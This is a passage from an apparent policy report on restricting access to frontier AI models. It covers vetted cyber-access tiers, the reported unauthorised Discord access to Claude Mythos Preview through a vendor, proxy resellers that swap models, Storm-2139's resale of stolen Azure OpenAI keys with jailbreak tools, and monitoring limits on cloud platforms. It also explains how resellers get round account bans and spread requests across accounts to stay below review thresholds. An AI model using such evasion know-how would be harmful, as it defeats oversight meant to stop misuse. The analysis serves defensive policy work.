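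US law doesn't clearly require either kind of check. Banks must know their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act, but R Street notes that the act doesn't apply to AI companies. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. Export law could still create a duty to check users. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. If it becomes law and the Commerce Department applies it to AI models, providers will need some way to establish each user's legal status.

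## Limited release to vetted users

A developer can sell everyone a guarded version of a model and reserve a less guarded version for customers it has checked. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research, and the company attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Customers doing ordinary work therefore lose very little by using Fable, while security professionals and biologists, who can lose much more, can apply for Mythos.

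With this approach, the developer has to guess less about each request. Anthropic checks an applicant once and then answers many requests that it would block from a stranger. Wrongly approving an applicant is therefore more serious than misjudging a single request, because it unlocks everything the applicant's level of access allows.

### How developers vet applicants

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security work, all of which now include Mythos 5.2.

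| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

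Applicants describe their security work and go through Anthropic's usual identity check. For Red Team Access, an organisation also supplies evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A testing firm might offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm can qualify with two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, so Anthropic partly relies on the firm's word. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

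Anthropic may turn down an applicant whose identity is genuine. In the October edition of *Cyber Verification Program*, the company said it considers whether somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or the police.

These checks are better at showing that someone is a security professional than that they are honest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) from both. Anthropic invites individuals, including bug bounty hunters, to apply for Defense Access.

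Anthropic therefore also monitors approved users. By default it retains their traffic for 30 days, and staff can review what its automated systems flag. Organisations that have an exemption from retention can keep it for internal work. Defense Access users must currently replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting such keys on 15 December. Another case in the misuse report shows why Anthropic limits these keys. Criminals used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and would have had to steal another to continue if it had expired after a week.

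OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

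OpenAI said it wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated checks because it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used the model, especially if they stored no data or came through another company's platform. The programme's current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for identification and a professional reason, and OpenAI concedes there that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

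### Project Glasswing and the April access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. It wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

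On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small private group on the chat platform Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day it launched. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

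The other details come from Bloomberg's source and from material Bloomberg saw, including screenshots and a live demonstration. A member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's access to reach Mythos. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the members described themselves as curious. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reported that they had been building simple websites. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the evidence for what its members did with the model is largely their own account.

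Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. The group still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (AI Pulse, 2026), a brief summary of an article in The Verge, reports that the group had access for two weeks before somebody cut it off. This fits the dates, but it is weak evidence and the only indication of how the access ended.

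If the reports are right, Anthropic either failed to notice the group for two weeks or noticed and did not stop it. The members reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. Monitoring for cyberattacks would be unlikely to flag someone building a website, even if that person had no right to use the model. To catch such a group, a developer has to check whether each user is authorized as well as what they ask for.

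### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose that each of 40 organisations has a 1% chance of letting in somebody unauthorised, and that these chances are independent. The probability that none of them leaks is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so the probability of at least one leak is 33%. For n organisations that each have a chance p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Organisations | Chance of at least one leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one leak if p = 1% |
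|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Project Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organisations to about 200 in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). To keep the overall chance of a leak at 33% with 200 members, the chance of a leak through any one member would have to fall from 1% to 0.2%. Anthropic required new members to meet its security requirements before they got access, which should have lowered the chance per member, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

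The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the organisations' chances of a leak are unlikely to be independent. Many companies use the same contractors and login software, so one weakness could expose several of them. If each organisation's chance of a leak stays the same, this overlap makes it less likely that there will be at least one leak, but more likely that a leak will involve several organisations.

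Counting organisations is also misleading, because people hold the access. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the Glasswing companies. If 40 organisations each gave 50 people access, 2,000 people would have it. For an organisation's risk of a leak to stay at 1%, each of its 50 people could have only about a one in 5,000 chance of causing one, whether by sharing a password, losing a laptop or taking a bribe. Anthropic's current limits of 75 and 25 users address this problem in the two higher tiers.

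Contractors and vendors also have access. The April group apparently got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, which a count of Glasswing members would not include. Even careful vetting of partners would not prevent a leak through a firm the developer hired to test the model. If Anthropic's supplier had a 20% chance of a leak, adding it to the 40 organisations would raise the total chance from 33% to 46%.

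### Claims of wider access

Proxy resellers, who sell access through accounts they control, were reportedly offering Mythos in June 2026, but the evidence is much weaker than in the April case. An advertisement is poor evidence of which model the buyer gets. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 proxy services and found that many substituted other models. In one test, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored almost 84%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*. A substitute for Mythos would be even harder to spot, because few buyers have used the real model. No public test seems to have confirmed that any reseller supplied Mythos.

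The White House's reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access is also uncertain evidence of a leak. Albergotti relied on one source and could not establish which organisation was involved or how it got access. Wired later reported that the White House had been alarmed by alleged Chinese ties at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which had joined Glasswing in early June. SK Telecom denied having such ties, though its parent group has major business interests in China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. If SK Telecom was the organisation that worried officials, there may have been no leak, only a disagreement about whether Anthropic should have approved it as a partner.

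### Whether limited release still helps

Defenders of limited release can accept that some access will leak. They argue that an imperfect head start is still valuable, that a few unauthorised users are much less dangerous than millions, and that a developer can cut off anyone who uses a model on its servers.

Glasswing's first partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months, and Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would give the April partners a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months. But attackers can still exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and fixing them. The partners also had no head start over the Discord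 group, if the reports are correct.

The lead also goes only to defenders the developer selects. Tech Brew noted a report that CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos in April while the Discord group was using it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

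Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. If it gave direct access to 100,000 organisations, each with a 1% chance of a leak, it could expect about 1,000 leaks. With a release that large, the distinction between a limited and a general release would be much less useful.

A developer can give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This helps many more defenders without letting them misuse the model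 directly. The list of flaws is still sensitive, because a thief could use it before the customer fixes them.

Whether a few leaks matter less than general availability depends on who gets access through them. A handful of hobbyists making websites do almost no harm, but one intelligence service could do more damage with Mythos than thousands of hobbyists. Lindner concluded that if members of a random online forum had got in, China must have done so already. That is speculation, but he has a point that the April case came to light because the group was willing to show a journalist what it could do, which a spy would not do.

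Anthropic's September misuse report is moderately reassuring. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cyberattacks used Fable or Mythos, although one case of illicit distillation involved a model of that class. But the report can only include activity that Anthropic found, and the company seems to have needed a news story to find or stop the April group.

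Anthropic can act quickly once it knows whose access to revoke. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked, days after the company joined. The Discord group apparently kept its access for two weeks because nobody had identified it. Even prompt revocation stops only future requests. If an unauthorised user has already asked Mythos for a flaw in a widely used program, the answer stays useful until the program's maintainers fix the flaw and its users install the update.

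## Resale of access

Proxy resellers, unauthorised services that sell access through accounts they control, make it hard for a developer to know whose access to revoke. The customer sends a prompt to the reseller, which forwards it to the developer under one of its own accounts and passes back the answer. The developer sees only the reseller's account, and the customer needs neither an account with the developer nor a foreign bank card.

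Some authorised companies also provide access to models that others developed. OpenRouter offers programmers a single connection to many developers' models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such companies from resellers, which it calls shadow APIs, by how openly they operate.

| Feature | Documented channel | Proxy reseller |
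|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | Public | Undisclosed |
| Credentials | The customer's own | The reseller's |
| Operator | A company that outsiders can verify | Usually an individual |
| Terms and privacy policy | Published | Often missing |
| Regions served | Only those the developer allows | Also those it blocks |

A service counts as a shadow API only if it sells indirect access to a proprietary model, gets around the developer's regional limits, uses its own credentials or credits, and does not disclose how it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues exclude OpenRouter because it discloses its routing. They also exclude software that forwards requests under the user's own credentials, because the developer can still see whose account it is.

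### The market and its prices

In China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models, people call services that resell access to them transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market in which most participants do only one or two jobs. Suppliers collect accounts and the phone numbers, payment cards and identities that the accounts require. Proxy operators connect customers to a pool of accounts, take payment and replace any account that the developer closes. The customers include professors, students, programmers and companies. Secondary resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. If a developer shuts out one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can take over.

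The size of the market is uncertain. One occupant of a Beijing office building claimed that six of its roughly 30 tenants resold access, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, gives 80,000 servers in the headline but just over 10,800 in the summary. There may be fewer operators than servers, since one operator may run many. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, but some of that use may come from Chinese users who connect through Singapore, as Qian did.

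Access through a transfer station usually costs 70–90% less than the official price. A common rate is one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of use. People in the trade call the business "one fish, three meals" because an operator can profit from each customer in three ways.

Some operators resell access that cost them little. Developers give new accounts free credit, offer discounts to companies and universities, and sell flat-rate subscriptions that cost much less than the same use through the API. Operators exploit all of these, and some divide one subscription among several customers. Others buy accounts opened with stolen or fraudulent cards. Qian found it difficult to verify what share of the market these accounts make up.

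An operator can also cheat its customers by sending their requests to a cheaper model than the one they chose, or by inflating the number of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure use. Some of this inflation is a side effect of switching accounts. Developers charge much less for material that an account has recently submitted, and customers lose this discount when the operator moves them to another account.

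Finally, an operator can sell its records, since every prompt and answer passes through its server. Records of programming work would be especially valuable for training other models, because they contain long chains of reasoning and solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers have said that operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the data. Qian marks this as unverified, because nobody has shown that operators systematically collect and sell records, or who buys them. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face with no clear source, but people with their own accounts could have made them.

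Qian argues that prices as low as 5 or 10% of the official rate require the sale of data. Whether they do depends on how much use a subscription allows. If a $200 subscription allowed use that would cost $2,000 through the API, an operator could charge 10% of the official price and break even without selling data. Larger discounts are harder to explain this way. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, lists ten services with median discounts of 94–98% and describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. To break even at a 98% discount, the operator would need $10,000 of use from the $200 subscription. The operator might make up the difference with free credit, stolen cards or data sales, or might not be supplying what it advertised.

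### Whether buyers get the advertised model

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, started this investigation with published research, because many researchers release their code, and the code shows which service it calls. Among 2,113 papers with code from two AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that called the same addresses, collected any new addresses from those projects, and repeated the search until they found no more.

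This yielded 17 services that appeared in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing.

The researchers audited three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. (According to some accounts, including Qian's, they audited all 17.) They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one service). To identify the model behind each endpoint, they used a fingerprinting program that sends it a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models.

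Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the check because their answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. Another three most resembled the advertised model but still differed from it substantially. On two of the services, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so a failed check doesn't always mean the customer got something worse.

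Chance is unlikely to explain eleven failures. When the researchers tried the program on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure. A reseller could also change a model's answers by secretly adding instructions to the prompts, and outside tests can't reliably detect this.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical questions through the official API but about 37% through three resellers. All three resellers' versions passed the fingerprint check, so the drop probably has a cause other than model swapping, although Qian cites it as evidence of swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, though they could not confirm it. Each reseller's answers were consistent with the official version's on between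 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. The similarity of these rates suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

Quality varied a good deal between services. On mathematics and science tests, one reseller's scores averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official scores, and another's averaged 9.81 points below. Paying more did not protect customers, because price did not predict how far a model's accuracy fell.

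Resale can also mislead safety researchers. Under one jailbreak technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and less than 0.7 through the resellers. A researcher who tested it through a reseller would have thought the official model safer than it was.

The audit covered September to December 2025, and its results may be out of date because resellers can change suppliers without notice. Its search started from research code, so it would have missed services that mainly sell to commercial programmers. The researchers tested no Anthropic models, so the failure rate they found is weak evidence about resold access to Claude.

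If buyers in a blocked region pay for GPT-5 and receive GLM-4-9B, they haven't obtained the restricted model, so counts of resellers' customers overstate how many people get past the restriction. These buyers also lose the official service's safeguards, usually without knowing it.

### Stolen credentials

Some resellers use accounts that belong to other people. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected login details that Microsoft's customers had left publicly exposed and used them to access the Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. They resold this access with tools for bypassing the safeguards and instructions for making forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

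In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, the company said the seizure helped it investigate further. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

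Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on laws against hacking, circumventing technical locks, trademark infringement and organised crime, and makes two claims under Virginia law. It doesn't claim that the defendants broke a contract with Microsoft. This fits Henderson and Lemley's view that a developer has a firmer claim against someone who gets around a login than against a customer who jailbreaks a model. Microsoft also had an argument for suing foreign defendants in Virginia, because organisations there administer the .org and .net web addresses the defendants used.

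The lawsuit alarmed the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people whom Microsoft suspected of belonging to the group emailed its lawyers to blame others. Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, that it cut off the group's revenue. The entry mentions no arrest or judgment, although entries for other cases mention arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. Microsoft disrupted the service and exposed some of the people behind it, but there is no public sign that a court has punished them.

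Microsoft has better figures for an earlier case against Storm-1152, a group that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. The group did the same job as the suppliers in Qian's market, though the case didn't concern reselling access to AI models. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60%. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

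### What happens to the other safeguards

When a request arrives through a reseller, the developer sees the reseller's internet address and the details of whoever opened the account. That person may not know what the account is for. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass identity checks for others. If the police ask who sent a harmful prompt, the developer's records may lead them to one of these people. The reseller may know the real user's identity but has no reason to disclose it.

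Resale also makes bans less useful. When the developer closes an account, the operator moves its customers to another, and they may not notice. Qian says suppliers can help set up a whole new proxy within hours. An attacker who buys access this way can keep trying after each ban, so a low chance of success per account is much less reassuring.

Counts of banned accounts are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and its total for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million. Neither figure separates resale from other violations. If a reseller loses 1,000 accounts and replaces them all, the company can report 1,000 more bans even though the same people are still using its models.

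Users' stories suggest that enforcement is also erratic. In *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans, the Chinese journalist 袁 (2026) describes a user whose new account Anthropic closed after one minute. Another user kept three accounts without trouble despite setting a computer to Shanghai time and telling Claude that they lived in mainland China. These are forum anecdotes, so they can't show how common either outcome is.

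Resellers make monitoring less effective by mixing many people's requests together. Suppose that staff review an account once it has made five suspicious requests, and that an attacker needs to make 100. On a single personal account, the attacker would trigger a review after five. If a reseller spreads the 100 requests at random over 200 accounts, each account receives an average of 0.5, and the chance that any account reaches five is only about 3%. The developer could lower the threshold, but it would then review many more harmless accounts.

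Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. Its Clio system found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Qian argues that this works less well against an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking stages, because the requests don't have to resemble one another. Qian also warns that a terrorist could plausibly get access by the same methods as a programmer in a blocked region. The concern is reasonable, but Qian gives no example of this happening, and a terrorist would have to trust an operator who can read, and may sell, every prompt.

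### What still works

Refusal training and classifiers still apply to any request that reaches the official model, because they depend mainly on the request's content. If Claude would refuse to write ransomware for a direct customer, it will usually refuse a reseller's customer as well. Resale therefore weakens restrictions on who can use a model much more than restrictions on what it can be used for. Storm-2139's tools show that a reseller can also sell help with jailbreaks, but each request must still get past the safeguards. A reseller can offer only what its accounts can reach, so it could sell a less guarded model such as Mythos only if a vetted customer had shared or lost control of its access.

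Developers can also make resale more expensive. Suppose an account costs its operator c dollars, including any subscription, and provides u dollars' worth of use a day at official prices. If it lasts L days before the developer closes it, the operator breaks even by charging this share of the official price:

c / (u · L)

With invented figures and u at $50 a day, the break-even prices are as follows.

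| Days before the account is closed | Account costs $50 | Account costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of the official price | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 200% |

Closing accounts ten times sooner has a much larger effect here than doubling their cost. Identity checks may add less to the cost than expected. Qian cites a black market where iris scans from Worldcoin, a digital identity project, sold for under $30 each. If a verified identity for a Claude account cost $30, a $50 account would cost $80, and the break-even price over ten days would rise only from 10% to 16%. Stolen accounts cost the operator even less, because the victim pays for the use.

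袁 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. An operator whose account is closed that quickly would have to use it up almost immediately to recover its cost. However, large-scale copying is probably easier to recognise than ordinary programming through a reseller. Publishing detection methods can also help people evade them. Within four hours of Anthropic's announcement, a Chinese blogger pointed out that ordinary users could learn from it how to avoid bans.

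Higher prices should reduce the number of forbidden users by more than they reduce the danger from them. A student who uses Claude because it is cheap may switch to a Chinese model when the discount disappears, but a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars from an attack can afford several times the official price.

Developers control some of the conditions that make resale profitable. They could offer less free credit or narrow the gap between subscription and API prices, though honest customers would then pay more. Developers may also earn money from customers who break the rules. According to 袁, Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that about 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of breach and doesn't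 show how much came through resellers, but it suggests strict enforcement can be expensive for the company.

Governments can reach parts of the market that developers can't. According to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), cryptocurrency helps facilitate the trade, which gives investigators some transactions to trace. Transfer stations are also illegal in China unless they have registered and passed a security assessment. Qian says that most small ones escape punishment, that the risk grows with size, and that the Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop its developers from using advanced American models.

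## Enforcing a developer's terms when another company's cloud serves the model

Cloud companies also stand between a developer and its model's users, but openly and under a contract with the developer. Many banks and hospitals buy access to models through a cloud company because they already trust one with their data. The developer then depends on the cloud company for much of its information about misuse.

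Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. The developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team runs. AWS's *Data protection* explains that developers have no access to these accounts, so they can't read the logs or customers' prompts and answers. Customers send their requests to AWS and pay AWS for them.

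The customer still has a contract with the developer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's terms, including its usage policy and its list of supported countries. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the model. Anthropic may suspend customers it reasonably believes are breaking the rules, and AWS may suspend customers who break its own policies or the developer's.

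Anthropic therefore has the authority to cut off a Bedrock customer, but AWS has the evidence. Under an earlier version of the Bedrock terms, AWS sent Anthropic notices of how much a customer used the service and whether it had submitted harmful content, but did not share the content itself. Customers must also submit a usage form before they first use Claude, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), although one form from an organisation's main account covers all its other accounts. With only a notice and a form, Anthropic could question a customer but would struggle to check the answers.

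Serving a model through another company's cloud affects monitoring more than blocking. Fable's classifiers also work on Bedrock, and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page of rules for its most capable models, says that the classifiers apply to all traffic on every cloud. However, the developer may lose the ability to examine many requests together afterwards.

### How Bedrock's rules changed during 2026

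| | April | June, for Fable 5 | Since September, for Fable 5 and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of prompts and answers | None | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Sharing with Anthropic | None | A condition of access | None |
| Human review | None | Anthropic's reviewers | AWS staff |

In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. Classifiers labelled requests and answers with a type of harm and a level of confidence, and AWS looked for recurring patterns in the results. AWS said it didn't store the text and might share anonymised classifier metrics with developers. Anthropic could use such metrics to estimate how common a kind of misuse was on Bedrock, but not to identify the customer responsible and ban them from its own API.

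AWS's terms gave it more power than it said it was using. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the 1 June version already let Bedrock store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock on 9 June with a new requirement that customers turn on a setting called provider_data_share. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* lists it as the only setting these models accepted. The setting allowed AWS to share prompts and answers with Anthropic, to be kept for up to 30 days and reviewed by humans. Older Claude models kept their existing rules, which left a small gap in what Anthropic could see. If Fable's classifiers blocked a request and the customer's software passed it to Opus 4.8, AWS didn't share Opus's answer with Anthropic.

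The companies gave conflicting accounts of where the data went. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", but in a product notice the same day, AWS (2026) said that Bedrock keeps data within AWS infrastructure. Anthropic also said on its support page that retained Bedrock data stayed in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that the data might stay on AWS's servers while Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. It is unclear how much of the data Anthropic read.

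Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew both models from every customer. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requested the withdrawal because of the US export order. A developer can therefore have a model removed from another company's cloud quickly and without seeing any prompts, but to remove a single offender, it must first identify them.

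The sharing requirement lasted less than three months. AWS's terms of 20 August still provided for transfers to Anthropic, but the 1 September version dropped the clause, as ConductAtlas recorded. On 7 September, a post by AWS (2026) described a new setting, aws_review, under which Amazon's own staff carry out the review. The old setting still exists, but AWS no longer shares anything under it. AWS's post gave no reason for the change. Customer pressure is the most likely reason, because on the day the terms changed Anthropic announced a programme for companies that had found its retention rule difficult.

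The November version of AWS's *Data retention* says that the new rules also cover Fable 5.2 and that AWS may review any request to the models they cover. A version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from before Fable 5.2's release limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A bank's lawyers would want to know which page is right, since a classifier might flag very few of the bank's conversations.

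For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag. This exposes much less of a customer's data, but when somebody discovers a new jailbreak, AWS can search only the conversations that were already flagged, whereas with Fable it can search everything from the past 30 days.

Some companies are temporarily exempt from data retention. AWS promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, meaning it stores none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in the exemption, but only for a company's own internal applications. Anthropic no longer receives Bedrock's prompts, but AWS's *Data retention* said in October that Anthropic managed eligibility for Claude, so it still has a say in whose prompts AWS must store.

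### Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and aggregators

An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* says that Google hosts and manages Claude on Google Cloud, and that Anthropic has no technical access to customers' content there. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' data retention for Fable on Google Cloud, says that the data stays there, and refers customers to Google for details. Google also appears to do its own monitoring. GitHub tells its users that Google does not log GitHub's prompts for abuse monitoring, which suggests that Google logs some other customers' prompts.

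Anthropic's contract may entitle it to more customer data than it receives when another company's cloud serves its models. A version of its *Service Specific Terms* with rules for its most capable models lets Anthropic retain and review customers' data, including data from use through a cloud. Anthropic currently receives none of this data from Amazon Bedrock, but its terms would already allow sharing if the two companies agreed to resume it.

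Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, works quite differently. Customers pay for Claude through their Azure bill, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic runs the model. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two versions, one in which prompts and answers pass through Microsoft's machines and another in which they pass through Anthropic's. Anthropic sells and runs Claude in both.

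When customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft provides the connection and handles infrastructure and identity data, so it knows which account is calling the model, while Anthropic processes the prompts. InfoQ (2026) reported that automated safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic can therefore enforce its policy on Foundry much as it does on its own API, but some customers won't accept this. InfoQ quoted a practitioner who said a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude through Foundry.

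AWS customers can also choose Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. They log in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic handles the retained data. Customers worried about confidentiality will probably prefer Bedrock, as will attackers who don't want Anthropic to see their requests.

| Route to Fable 5.2 | Who runs the model | Who handles retained prompts and answers | Whether Anthropic's staff can review flagged content |
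|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google, in its own cloud | Unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on either company's machines | Anthropic | Yes |
| An aggregator | Whichever provider the aggregator uses | That provider | Depends on the provider |

The table describes the default, and exempt companies have different arrangements. A classified government cloud can shut the developer out further still.

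Aggregators such as OpenRouter add another intermediary between the developer and the customer. Eden AI, a similar service, says that by default it doesn't store prompts or answers, though it may keep limited metadata such as timestamps and the providers a customer chose. It also says it doesn't control how those providers process data. An aggregator like this could tell an investigator when a customer used Claude but probably not what the customer asked.

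Ordinary software companies can create the same problem. The database company ClickHouse offers its customers AI features that use models on Bedrock, and its *Applicable model developer terms* makes customers responsible for following each developer's rules. If a customer misuses Claude, AWS may see only ClickHouse's account. Suspending that account would cut off every other customer who relies on it, so AWS would do better to ask ClickHouse to find the offender.

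The seller also varies. Microsoft itself sells xAI's Grok models on Foundry, so the customer's main contract is with Microsoft. Microsoft's terms name xAI as a third-party beneficiary, which gives xAI the right to enforce its acceptable use policy against the customer, though it would still need evidence of a violation.

### What customers stand to lose

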